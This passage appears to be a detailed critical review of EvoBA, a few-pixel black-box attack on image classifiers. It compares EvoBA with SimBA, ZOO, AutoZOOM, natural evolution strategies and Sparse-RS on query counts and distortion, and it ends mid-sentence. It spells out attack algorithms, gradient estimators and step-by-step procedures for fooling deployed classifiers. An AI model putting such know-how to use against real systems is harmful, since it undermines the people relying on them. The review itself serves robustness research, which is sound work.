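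The cosine basis needed fewer queries than the pixel basis for most ImageNet images, with a median of 582 against 944 in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks its median was also lower, at 4,854 against 7,038, but its mean was higher, at 8,824 against 7,899. The cosine search failed on a few percent of the images within 60,000 queries, whereas the pixel search succeeded on all of them. Restricting the search to smooth patterns makes each step more productive but can exclude the changes that some images need. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the cosine basis had no advantage.

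The cosine basis is useless for a few-pixel attack because a single kept step alters nearly the whole picture, though only very slightly. In one colour channel of a 224 × 224 image, a step of 0.2 changes no entry by more than 0.0018, less than half of one level in an ordinary image file with 256 levels per colour. If the attacker had to send such files, rounding would erase any first step, so the probability would not change and SimBA would reject every direction. With this basis, SimBA needs a classifier that accepts finer values, or a larger ε.

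Lord and colleagues call SimBA an especially basic form of coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time. Their own attack also tests both signs of each direction, but it first tries the gradient of a substitute model instead of a random direction. It needs a median of 6 queries on the VGG network. Unlike SimBA, it requires a suitable substitute model.

### ZOO measures one slope at a time

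AutoZOOM grew out of ZOO, for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimising a function using only its values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, start from a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner and replace its gradient with an estimate. For an untargeted attack they minimise

$$f(x)=\|x-x_0\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big\{\log F_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}\log F_k(x),\,-\kappa\Big\}$$

where x₀ is the original image, c weights the two parts and κ ≥ 0 sets how clearly a rival class should win. The second part is a margin between log probabilities. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, since a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the probability.

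To estimate the slope of f for channel entry i, ZOO raises that entry by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two results:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is the direction that changes only entry i. The estimate is accurate if h is small, but it covers one entry and takes two queries. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Chen and colleagues attack, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with 268,203 entries, so one complete gradient requires 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds per query, that is about three hours, and the attack may need hundreds of gradients.

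ZOO therefore estimates the slopes of only 128 randomly chosen entries at a time, which takes 256 queries, and updates those entries before picking another 128. It also searches for a pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image. The pattern has only 3,072 entries, so one pass over them takes 6,144 queries. If progress stalls, ZOO switches to a larger pattern and samples more often from the regions that have changed most.

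### AutoZOOM tests all entries at once

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, dispense with single entries. They draw a random direction u of length 1, which changes every entry a little, and measure the slope along it:

$$g=b\cdot\frac{f(x+\beta u)-f(x)}{\beta}\cdot u$$

The fraction is the slope, β is the small distance moved, and b is a scaling factor. This estimate takes two queries whatever the size of the image. It is very rough because a random direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.002 for Inception-v3's images. The estimate still has the right sign, so a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers f.

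Averaging over q random directions gives a better estimate ḡ for q + 1 queries, because all q slopes share the query at x. Tu and colleagues prove a bound on its mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar g-\nabla f\|_2^2\le 4\eta\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2+\Big(2+\frac{1}{q}\Big)(b\beta L)^2,\qquad \eta=\Big(\frac{b}{d}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac{d}{q}\Big)+\Big(1-\frac{b}{d}\Big)^2$$

L limits how quickly the gradient can change between nearby images. The term containing L becomes negligible if β is small enough, and Tu and colleagues use β = 1/d. That leaves η, which is smallest when b = dq/(2q + d). For small q this is almost exactly q, so AutoZOOM sets b = q.

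With the best b, η equals 1 − q/(2q + d). For d = 268,203, η is 0.999996 with one direction and 0.999985 with four. Lowering η to 0.75 would take about 134,000 directions per estimate. A few extra directions barely improve the bound, which is an argument for using only one.

However, the bound doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Even with unlimited directions, it allows an error of 2‖∇f‖², twice the error of guessing a gradient of zero, which takes no queries. If f is close to linear around the image, we can calculate the error directly. With b = q, it is about (1 − q/d)‖∇f‖², which is slightly better than guessing zero, and a few more directions again make little difference.

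AutoZOOM therefore uses q = 1 until it finds an adversarial image. It then raises q and continues from that image, using the steadier estimates to shrink the L2 size of the change, and returns the successful image with the smallest change. On ImageNet, raising q above 4 in this second stage helped little. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues found that q = 1 alone gave changes similar in size to ZOO's.

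ZOO and AutoZOOM both depend on measuring the effect of very small changes to the image. ZOO sets h to 0.0001, about one-fortieth of the step between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file, and AutoZOOM's β is below 0.000004 on a full-size ImageNet picture. The classifier has to accept inputs that precise and report its probabilities with enough digits to show the effect.

### A smaller space to search

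In theory, the error of methods of this kind after T steps shrinks like √(d/T), where d is the number of entries being searched, so ten times as many entries can require ten times as many steps. AutoZOOM therefore also searches for a small pattern, which a decoder turns into the full-size change. The pattern has 3,072 entries on ImageNet, 1.15% of the original number, and 192 instead of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

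Tu and colleagues offer two decoders. The bilinear one enlarges the pattern as if it were a small image, blending neighbouring values. The other is half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. After training the network, the attacker keeps only the reconstructing half and uses it to turn patterns into changes. The attacker hopes that changes resembling parts of real images will disturb a classifier more efficiently.

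Training the autoencoder needs no queries, but it does need suitable images. For CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues trained it on 9,900 of the 10,000 test images and attacked images from the other 100. For ImageNet, they trained it on about 9,000 images from ten classes, and all the attacked images and target classes came from the same ten. A real attacker may not have training images that match the attacked images so closely. Even with this match, the autoencoder reduced queries only slightly on ImageNet, to an average of 13,525 from 14,229 with bilinear resizing. On CIFAR-10 it cut queries by a quarter to a half or more, depending on the settings. Tu and colleagues recommend the bilinear version for testing robustness because it needs no training.

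The smaller space helped most on large images. On ImageNet, searching the autoencoder's smaller space took at least 95% fewer queries than searching the full-size image, where the attack could not succeed within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it took only 35 to 40% fewer. If queries were proportional to dimension, CIFAR-10's sixteenfold reduction would have cut them by about 94%, so the theory predicts the size of the gain poorly.

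### The saving of at least 93%

Tu and colleagues claim that AutoZOOM needs at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO. They ran targeted attacks on 50 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image nine times, once for every wrong class, and each ImageNet image once, with a random target. All the attacks weighted the misclassification part of the objective by λ, with starting values of 0.1, 1 and 10 tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean number of queries to the first success, with the reduction relative to ZOO in brackets.

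| Data set and starting λ | ZOO | AutoZOOM, bilinear | AutoZOOM, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 35,738 | 2,466 (93.1%) | 2,428 (93.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 25,538 | 2,049 (92.0%) | 1,524 (94.0%) |
| ImageNet, 10 | 2,226,405 | 14,229 (99.4%) | 13,525 (99.4%) |

The claim of at least 93% holds for the autoencoder version, but the bilinear version falls one percentage point short on CIFAR-10. Ilie and colleagues misstate the claim as "up to 93%".

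On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues calculate every saving against ZOO at λ = 0.1, its slowest setting, which overstates the savings at larger λ. On MNIST, they report a 98.6% saving for the autoencoder version at λ = 10, but ZOO needed only 13,325 queries at that λ, so the saving at equal λ is 96.2%. The figures in the table compare equal values of λ.

In this test, ZOO searched the same reduced space with the same bilinear resizing as the bilinear version of AutoZOOM, so AutoZOOM's savings there come mainly from its random-direction estimate. ZOO uses 256 queries per iteration, while AutoZOOM uses two. On MNIST, ZOO needed about 140 iterations and the bilinear AutoZOOM needed about 1,230, nearly nine times as many, but each AutoZOOM iteration used 1/128 as many queries. Chen and colleagues chose batches of 128 to make good use of a graphics processor, so part of the gap may exist because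 ZOO was tuned for speed rather than for fewer queries. The comparison did not test ZOO with smaller batches.

AutoZOOM's first successful images are also more distorted, with about three times ZOO's per-pixel L2 distortion on ImageNet. Tu and colleagues extend the 93% claim to attacks that must reach the same distortion, but their MNIST results don't quite support this, since the autoencoder version used 90 to 96% fewer queries than ZOO, depending on λ. On ImageNet the saving stayed above 99%, and AutoZOOM succeeded on all of the images while ZOO succeeded on only 76%.

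### Natural evolution strategies also estimate a gradient

EvoBA is described as an evolution strategy, but it differs from natural evolution strategies, which work more like AutoZOOM. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) contrasts the two approaches. An ordinary evolution strategy selects the best candidates, as EvoBA does, while a natural evolution strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution and uses all their scores to estimate how to shift that distribution towards better ones.

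Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, turned this into an attack. They draw n random noise patterns u_i, add each one to the current image and also subtract it, and compute

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where P is the probability of a class and σ sets the strength of the noise. The attack then moves every entry by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the estimate, while keeping the L∞ size within a limit.

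In a hypothetical example, an image has only two entries, the noise patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and σ = 0.1. The true class's probability is 0.80 after adding σ times the first pattern to the image and 0.90 after subtracting it. For the second pattern, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.86. The gradient estimate is 2.5 × [−0.10 × (1, 1) − 0.02 × (1, −1)] = (−0.30, −0.20). By this estimate, raising either entry lowers the probability, and the first entry has 1.5 times the effect of the second. A search that only ranks candidates would raise both entries by 0.1, because that gives the lowest probability, and would use the other three results only to reject those candidates.

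Using all the query results helps when many small effects add up. But Gaussian noise changes every entry of the image, so this estimate doesn't produce a sparse change. An EvoBA child differs from its parent at only a few positions, and selecting the best child preserves that sparsity. Because EvoBA only ranks the scores, their scale doesn't affect its choice. Replacing probabilities with their logarithms would change the gradient estimate but not which child is chosen. Some natural evolution strategies also convert scores to ranks to remove the effect of scale, so the defining difference is whether a method combines the samples or selects one.

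Ilyas and colleagues point out that their version in effect measures slopes along random directions. It differs from AutoZOOM's estimator mainly in using Gaussian noise and testing it with both signs. They report needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. The method is still in use, and *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) includes it among the attacks for testing a newer type of network. EvoBA is simple even for an evolution strategy. *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) treats adapting the mutation distribution during the search as a defining feature of the family, but EvoBA draws its positions and colours from the same uniform distributions throughout.

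### The three attacks side by side

| | EvoBA | SimBA | AutoZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply needed, untargeted | top class and its probability | top class and its probability | top two classes and their probabilities |
| Quantity minimised | true class's probability | true class's probability | squared L2 size plus weighted margin |
| Limit on the change | stops at an L0 limit | L2 at most √T·ε | none fixed; the objective penalises L2 |
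| Training | none | none | none if bilinear; otherwise an autoencoder |
| Queries that can run in parallel | all G children | the two signs of one direction | q + 1, so two before the first success |
| Entries changed | up to 3B per generation | one per kept step (pixel basis) | nearly all |

Ilie and colleagues write that AutoZOOM requires the probabilities of all classes. But its untargeted objective needs only those of the original class and the most probable other class, because it uses the margin between them and counts that margin as zero once the other class becomes more probable. A targeted attack needs the probability of the target class, which may rank low.

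They also write that SimBA allows no parallelisation. Its steps must run in sequence, because each starts from the image the previous one produced. An attacker could still save time by sending both signs of a direction together, but this wastes a query whenever the first sign would have worked. AutoZOOM has the same limitation in its first phase, with two queries per step. All three methods can attack many images at the same time, so EvoBA's parallelism is an advantage only within an attack on a single image.

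Ilie and colleagues had no L0 figures for AutoZOOM but considered it very likely that the attack changes most pixels. Its construction makes this close to certain. A random direction has practically no entries that are exactly zero, and the decoder spreads each value of the small pattern over a patch of the image, about nine pixels across on ImageNet. The L2 penalty does not counteract this, because it is lower for many tiny changes than for a few large ones. Changing 100 entries by 0.01 each adds 0.01 to the squared L2 size, while changing one entry by 1 adds 1. The main exceptions are entries already at 0 or 1, such as parts of the black background of an MNIST digit, which stay unchanged when the attack pushes them outside the valid colour range.

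## Does the evolutionary search beat SimBA and AutoZOOM on queries and pixels?

EvoBA changes far fewer pixels than SimBA and almost certainly far fewer than AutoZOOM, but it does not consistently need fewer queries. In the tables Ilie and colleagues report, AutoZOOM needs fewer queries than EvoBA on two of the three data sets, and on the third the better version of SimBA needs about as many as EvoBA, although they write in their introduction that EvoBA needs fewer than either.

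The table below gives one EvoBA configuration per data set. "Random restarts" is a control that changes random pixels without selecting among the results. The means cover only successful attacks.

| Data set | Attack | Figures | Classifier | Images | Success | Mean queries | Mean L0 | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EvoBA(1,10) | own run | LeNet | 200 | 100% | 301.4 | 29.3 | 3.69 |
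| MNIST | SimBA, pixel | own run | same LeNet | 200 | 56% | 196.9 | 48.2 | 2.37 |
| MNIST | Random restarts | own run | same LeNet | 200 | 60.5% | 576.1 | 94.0 | 5.59 |
| MNIST | AutoZOOM, bilinear | copied | Carlini–Wagner network | 50 | 100% | 98.8 | not reported | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | EvoBA(1,30) | own run | ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 100% | 178.6 | 17.7 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimBA, pixel | own run | same ResNet-50 | 50 | 100% | 206.5 | 99.5 | 1.73 |
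| CIFAR-10 | Random restarts | own run | same ResNet-50 | not stated | 69.5% | 161.2 | 97.2 | 3.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimBA, pixel | copied | another ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 100% | 322 | not reported | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimBA, cosine | copied | another ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 100% | 353 | not reported | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM, bilinear | copied | Carlini–Wagner network | 50 | 100% | 85.6 | not reported | 1.99 |
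| ImageNet | EvoBA(1,15) | own run | ResNet-50 | 50 | 100% | 1,242.4 | 247.3 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet | SimBA, pixel | copied | another ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 98.6% | 1,665 | at least 396 (inferred) | 3.98 |
| ImageNet | SimBA, cosine | copied | another ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 97.8% | 1,283 | not reported | 3.06 |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM, bilinear | copied | Inception-v3 | 50 | 100% | 1,695.3 | not reported | 6.06 |

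Only the rows marked "own run" compare attacks on the same classifier. Ilie and colleagues ran SimBA and the random control on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they never ran AutoZOOM, and on ImageNet they ran only EvoBA. All the ImageNet comparisons are therefore between different networks as well as different attacks.

The copied SimBA figures for CIFAR-10 also seem to come from targeted attacks, which are harder. Guo and colleagues don't label the attack type in the table that contains them, but they describe the accompanying histogram as one of targeted attacks. They also compare their averages with AutoZOOM's mean of 259 queries, which comes from targeted tests by Tu and colleagues. EvoBA's attacks were untargeted, so its lead over the copied figures of 322 and 353 queries is very weak evidence that it needs fewer queries than SimBA. The relevant comparison is with the local SimBA run, at 206.5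 queries.

### AutoZOOM needs fewer queries on small images

Ilie and colleagues copied the right numbers for AutoZOOM. The 99, 86 and 1,695 queries shown above are the untargeted results with a starting weight of 10, from a table in Tu and colleagues' supplement. Tu and colleagues counted queries up to the first misclassified image, which is also where EvoBA stops. In their targeted tests, the bilinear version with the same starting weight needed 612 queries on MNIST and 624 on CIFAR-10.

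By that count, EvoBA needs about three times as many queries as AutoZOOM on MNIST and twice as many on CIFAR-10. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge the CIFAR-10 gap when they discuss that experiment, although the gap contradicts their introduction. Every EvoBA configuration they tried on MNIST averaged at least 265 queries. These gaps are much too large to be due to chance differences in the images each team sampled.

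The differences in results could still come partly from the classifiers. Tu and colleagues attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Carlini and Wagner's work, whereas Ilie and colleagues attacked LeNet and ResNet-50. Ilie and colleagues say that AutoZOOM's CIFAR-10 target was Inception-v3, but Tu and colleagues used that network only for ImageNet. For MNIST, Ilie and colleagues suggest that AutoZOOM's target was probably harder to attack because it was trained with distillation, a technique once proposed as a defence. If so, the table understates AutoZOOM's advantage on MNIST.

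On ImageNet the order reverses, and EvoBA needs 27% fewer queries than AutoZOOM. The choice of classifier might explain the whole difference, because EvoBA attacked ResNet-50 and AutoZOOM attacked Inception-v3. Guo and colleagues ran SimBA against both networks and found Inception-v3 noticeably harder to attack, with some images taking more than 10,000 queries.

The samples are also small, at 50 images per attack. The query counts are skewed, so the standard deviation for each attack is plausibly about equal to its mean. In that case, the difference of 453 queries is about 1.5 standard errors, and two equally efficient attacks would differ by at least that much roughly one time in eight.

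The reversal may still have a real cause. AutoZOOM's reduced search space has sixteen times as many values on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and its query count rose about twentyfold between the two, compared with about sevenfold for EvoBA. The larger space could explain the steeper rise, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the change in classifier.

An attacker who also wants to keep the L2 size of the change small would have to let AutoZOOM run past its first success. Tu and colleagues set a distortion threshold for each data set, and AutoZOOM needed an average of 693 queries to reach it on MNIST, 104 on CIFAR-10 and 4,639 on ImageNet. The MNIST threshold corresponds to an L2 size of about 3.1, which is below EvoBA's average of 3.69, so many of EvoBA's digits would not meet it. On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM still needs fewer queries than EvoBA. The ImageNet threshold is loose, at about 13.4,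 and nearly all of EvoBA's images would meet it after far fewer queries than AutoZOOM used. The ImageNet comparison is the most favourable to EvoBA, but here too the two attacks were tested on different classifiers.

### Against SimBA, the result depends on the version

On ImageNet, EvoBA needs 1,242 queries on average, 25% fewer than the 1,665 SimBA needs when it changes single colour values. Under the same assumption about the spread, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. EvoBA's median is also lower, at 728.5 queries compared with 944 for SimBA.

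The evolutionary search's lead nearly disappears against SimBA's cosine version, which Guo and colleagues found more efficient on ImageNet. The evolutionary search averages 1,242 queries and SimBA 1,283, a difference of about a quarter of a standard error. Guo and colleagues give SimBA's mean as 1,283 in their table but 1,232 in their text, which would put SimBA slightly ahead.

The median favours SimBA more clearly, at 582 queries against EvoBA's 728.5. This suggests that SimBA's cosine search is faster on a typical image and that a few difficult images raise its mean. But a median from 50 images is also imprecise. If query counts roughly follow an exponential distribution, EvoBA's median has a standard error of about 175 queries, so the 146-query difference is too small to show which attack is typically faster.

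Ilie and colleagues used the pixel version of SimBA in their local runs because it is closer to an L0 attack, though they note that it is less efficient than the cosine version. This choice is sensible for comparing changed pixels, but it leaves SimBA's stronger version out of the query comparison on the data set where the difference matters most.

The local CIFAR-10 run is the cleanest query comparison in the paper, because both attacks faced the same ResNet-50 and succeeded on every image. EvoBA used 178.6 queries on average, 14% fewer than SimBA's 206.5. It also has the higher success rate in the paper's plot at query budgets up to 2,000. However, Ilie and colleagues attacked 2,000 images with EvoBA and only 50 with SimBA, so a single image moves SimBA's curve by two percentage points. If the standard deviation of SimBA's query counts is between 50% and 100% of their mean, the difference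 in average queries is one to two standard errors. EvoBA is probably a little more efficient here, but running both attacks on the same 50 images would have been a much sharper test.

To check how much EvoBA's results depend on chance, Ilie and colleagues attacked the same sample of 200 CIFAR-10 images ten times. The average number of queries stayed between 171 and 186, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the random draws of pixels and colours hardly affect an average over 200 images. The test didn't measure how much the average would change with different images, which is the larger uncertainty when a comparison uses 50 images.

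### SimBA's poor result on MNIST

SimBA fooled a LeNet on only 56% of the MNIST digits, while EvoBA fooled the same network on all of them. Ilie and colleagues suggest that a simple network trained on an easy task may be harder to attack. But EvoBA always succeeded and random guessing worked on 60.5% of the digits, so this network can't be very hard to fool in general.

SimBA's settings are a more likely cause. Ilie and colleagues kept the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues had used on ImageNet, where SimBA has about 150,000 colour values to try. An MNIST image has only 784, and SimBA may use each one once. Much of the image is black background, which SimBA can brighten but not darken. AutoZOOM's successful changes to MNIST digits had an average L2 size of 3.3. To reach that size in steps of 0.2, SimBA would need to keep at least (3.3 / 0.2)² ≈ 272 changes, more than a third of the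 image's pixels. A larger step would probably have raised its success rate, but Ilie and colleagues report no other setting.

The different success rates also distort the query counts. SimBA's mean of 197 covers only the 112 digits on which it succeeded, whereas EvoBA's mean of 301 covers all 200. To correct for this, Ilie and colleagues average the 112 digits that took EvoBA the fewest queries and get 192.8, just below SimBA's figure. But this selects the digits that were easiest for EvoBA rather than those on which SimBA succeeded. EvoBA's mean on any other 112 digits would be at least as high, and a rise of about 2% would put it above SimBA's. A fair comparison would average EvoBA's queries over SimBA's 112 successes.

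For SimBA on MNIST, the reported L0, the reported L2 or the stated step size must also be wrong. With steps of 0.2, a mean L0 of 48.16 allows a mean L2 of at most 0.2 × √48.16 ≈ 1.39, but Ilie and colleagues report 2.37, which would need about 140 changed pixels. The CIFAR-10 row is consistent, with a limit of 1.99 and a reported value of 1.73. If the MNIST L0 is the wrong figure, EvoBA's advantage in changed pixels is larger than the reported figures show.

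### What fifty successes out of fifty can show

Ilie and colleagues count EvoBA's 100% success rate on ImageNet as better than SimBA's 98.6% and 97.8%. An attack with a true success rate of 98.6% would succeed on all of 50 random images with probability 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%. For a rate of 97.8%, the probability is 33%. Either version of SimBA might well succeed on all 50 images too.

A result of 50 successes out of 50 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true success rate above about 94%. The CIFAR-10 result of 2,000 out of 2,000 is much more informative, because the true rate is then very probably above 99.8% for that classifier and those limits.

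Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on 1,000 images, enough to find a few on which it failed. EvoBA might also fail on some ImageNet images, especially because its limit of 1,000 changed entries would end the search after about 5,000 queries. Ilie and colleagues' appendix also compares EvoBA with two other attacks, which used so many more queries that sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference. On ResNet-50, the natural evolution strategy attack succeeded on 85.4% of images with a mean of 28,174 queries, and Bandits-TD, another attack that estimates gradients, succeeded on 80.5% with a mean of 5,251. Guo and colleagues had run both with default settings.

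### EvoBA changes far fewer pixels than SimBA

On CIFAR-10, SimBA changed 99.5 channel entries on average, 5.6 times as many as EvoBA's 17.7 on the same classifier. The gap is wider in pixel positions. EvoBA's entries cover about six positions, whereas 99 entries chosen at random from the image's 3,072 would cover about 96, or sixteen times as many. EvoBA was also limited to 100 entries per image. Because SimBA's average is so close to that limit, many of its successful attacks would have exceeded it.

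On ImageNet, SimBA's L2 distance implies that it changes at least 396 entries on average, while EvoBA changes 247. Almost all of SimBA's 396 entries would be at different pixel positions, whereas EvoBA's are at about 82. It is fairly safe to conclude that EvoBA changes fewer entries and positions, even though the classifiers differ, because SimBA's minimum is 1.6 times EvoBA's count in entries and nearly five times in positions.

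SimBA's small fixed step accounts for part of the difference, because many small changes can have the same effect as a few large ones. The reported averages imply that the absolute changes, summed over all entries of a CIFAR-10 image, total between 15 and 20 for SimBA and roughly 8 at most for EvoBA. If SimBA made the same total change in steps as large as EvoBA's typical 0.43, it would still alter 35 to 46 entries, at least twice as many as EvoBA. This suggests that EvoBA also chooses more effective pixels, although the estimate assumes that a change twice as large has twice the effect, which is only roughly true. SimBA keeps any step that helps, however slightly, while EvoBA keeps the best of 30 attempts.

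EvoBA's perturbations are larger than SimBA's in L2. On ImageNet, EvoBA's average L2 of 6.09 is 53% above pixel SimBA's and twice that of the cosine version, although Ilie and colleagues describe it as only slightly higher than SimBA's. On CIFAR-10, they find it surprising that EvoBA has a smaller L2 than SimBA's published 2.04 and 2.21, but those figures seem to come from targeted attacks. In the local untargeted run, SimBA's L2 was 1.73 and EvoBA's was 1.82.

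Ilie and colleagues also report that EvoBA's L2 on ImageNet almost equals AutoZOOM's 6.06. Tu and colleagues give AutoZOOM's distortion per channel entry, so the total is that figure multiplied by the number of entries. This calculation reproduces the values Ilie and colleagues copied for MNIST (3.3) and CIFAR-10 (1.99), but it gives 8.1 for Inception-v3's 268,203 entries on ImageNet. Scaling 8.1 by the ratio of image sides, from 299 pixels to ResNet-50's usual 224, gives 6.07, so Ilie and colleagues may have adjusted for image size without saying so. Without that adjustment, EvoBA's L2 is 25% smaller than AutoZOOM's.

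### What selection adds to random guessing

The random control changes a batch of random pixels in the original image, checks whether the classifier is wrong, and starts again from the original if it isn't, without using the failed attempt to guide the next one. On CIFAR-10 it still succeeded on 69.5% of the images within 2,000 queries, and those successes took a mean of 161 queries, fewer than EvoBA's mean.

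That mean leaves out the 30.5% of images on which the control failed. If we count each failure as 2,000 queries, the control averages about 720 per image, four times EvoBA's 179. The control also changes 97 entries, or 32 positions, which is close to the limit of 100, while EvoBA needs about six positions. The control's L2 size is 2.1 times EvoBA's according to the table, though Ilie and colleagues give 1.4 in their text.

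With a budget below 112 queries, the random control succeeds on more images than EvoBA(1,30), which has changed at most four positions by then. The control changes 32 at once, and almost any change of that size is enough to get a fragile image misclassified. EvoBA could also change more positions early by raising B or lowering G, but Ilie and colleagues ran only one configuration on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST the control has no such advantage. It averages 576 queries on the 60.5% of digits where it succeeds, nearly twice EvoBA's mean over all the digits.

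These results show that keeping the best child and building on it makes a large difference to both success and the number of pixels changed. They don't completely isolate the effect of selection, because the control also changes many more pixels per attempt and restarts every time. A closer control would run EvoBA unchanged except for picking the next parent at random from each generation, so that any difference in success would come from selection alone.

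### Why EvoBA finishes sooner

On the same laptop, EvoBA took 1.91 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and SimBA took 26.15. EvoBA was almost 14 times as fast, although it sent only 14% fewer queries. Nearly all of the speedup came from the time per query, which was about 0.011 seconds for EvoBA and 0.127 for SimBA.

The likely explanation is that EvoBA sends each generation as a batch, while SimBA works one step at a time. Going by the averages, EvoBA took about 0.32 seconds per generation of 30 images, only two and a half times as long as SimBA took for a single image. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022), which introduces an evolutionary attack with an L∞ limit, also cites parallel queries as a major advantage over most iterative attacks.

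The gap in time is wider on MNIST, where SimBA took 93 seconds per digit and EvoBA took between 1.94 and 4.58. SimBA's failed runs add to the gap here, because each can try both signs for all 784 pixels, which takes 1,568 queries after the first. If every failed run did so, SimBA averaged about 800 queries over all the digits, or 0.12 seconds per query. That is close to its time per query on CIFAR-10, even though LeNet is a far smaller network than ResNet-50. Most of the time was therefore probably the fixed overhead of calling the classifier, which batching spreads over many images.

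Sending queries in parallel greatly helps an attacker who targets a single image and mainly has to wait for replies, but it doesn't help one who pays for each query. For an average ImageNet image, EvoBA(1,15) takes about 83 rounds of replies. AutoZOOM takes about 850, with two queries per step before its first success, and cosine SimBA takes roughly 1,300 if it sends one query at a time.

### No independent test seems to exist

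No independent team appears to have published a test of EvoBA against SimBA and AutoZOOM on the same classifier. Zheng and colleagues' large benchmark would be the natural place for one, but it scores attacks under L2 and L∞ limits, which don't suit a search that changes a few pixels by large amounts.

Later papers on few-pixel attacks use other baselines. *Pixle* (2022), which rearranges an image's existing pixels, uses two earlier L0 attacks, OnePixel and ScratchThat. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) uses Sparse-RS as its black-box baseline. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) cite EvoBA as an earlier evolution strategy that minimises L0. They add that researchers have hardly explored how the choice of optimisation method affects score-based attacks.

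## What do other few-pixel attacks that read scores do differently?

Most other few-pixel attacks set the number of pixels to change before they start, then use their queries to find better positions and colours. EvoBA starts with no changed pixels and adds them until the classifier is wrong, never restoring one to its original value. The attacks below count changed pixel positions, not channel entries, and k is the number of positions an attack may change.

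### A fixed number of pixels from the start

The one-pixel attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai uses differential evolution to find the position and colour of the single pixel it changes, according to Williams and Li's *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation*. Each candidate is five numbers: a row, a column and three colour values. Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and makes a new one by adding part of the difference between two of them to a third. From candidates in rows 10, 14 and 20, for example, it might make one in row 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it scores better. As the population gathers around a good solution, the differences between candidates shrink, so the steps get smaller without any schedule.

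Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, works for any k:

1. Pick k positions at random and give each a random corner colour, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. There are eight such colours, including black and white.
2. Query the image and compute the margin between the true class and its strongest rival.
3. Restore some of the changed positions to their original colours, and give the same number of new positions random corner colours.
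4. Query the result. Keep the swap if the margin fell, and otherwise return to the previous image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out.

The search swaps fewer positions at a time as it goes on. With the settings that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses for undefended models, an attack on 50 positions begins by swapping 15 at a time and ends by swapping one.

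Sparse-RS changes all k positions from its first query, whereas EvoBA needs k generations to change that many. Sparse-RS undoes a bad swap, so it loses only one query. But it needs the two highest scores to compute the margin, and it must receive each reply before it can propose the next swap.

Croce and colleagues tested several attacks with 50 pixel positions on two ImageNet classifiers. The figures show the share of test images each classifier got wrong after the attack.

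| Attack | Attacker sees | Queries | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | scores | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| CornerSearch | scores | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀, estimated gradient | scores | 10,000 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| ADMM | scores | 10,000 | 30.3% | 29.0% |
| PGD₀, true gradient | weights | not applicable | 87.0% | 81.2% |

CornerSearch first tries all eight corner colours at every position, which takes 401,408 queries on these images, so Croce and colleagues ran it on 100 images instead of 500. PGD₀ follows the gradient and then cuts the change down to the allowed number of pixels. ADMM first finds a successful change and then reduces its L0. This comparison does not include EvoBA.

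A blind search can beat an attack that has the true gradient because the gradient is a poor guide to changes as large as a complete recolouring. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of recolouring one more pixel partway through an attack. The correlation was −0.09 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and −0.21 on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50.

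White-box attacks have since caught up in at least some tests. In the same paper's tests on that ResNet-50, with 50 positions, the newer gradient-based attack sparse-PGD left 3.7% of images correctly classified, compared with 5.3% for Sparse-RS.

### Why blind swapping works at all

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains the success of blind swaps with a simple additive model. In this model, an image has N positions, of which γ are helpful. Changing a helpful position lowers the margin by a fixed amount, changing any other position leaves it unchanged, and the attack succeeds once it has changed r helpful positions.

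Suppose the current set of k changed positions includes j helpful ones. Swapping one random position for another improves the set only if the swap drops an unhelpful position and adds a helpful one, which has probability

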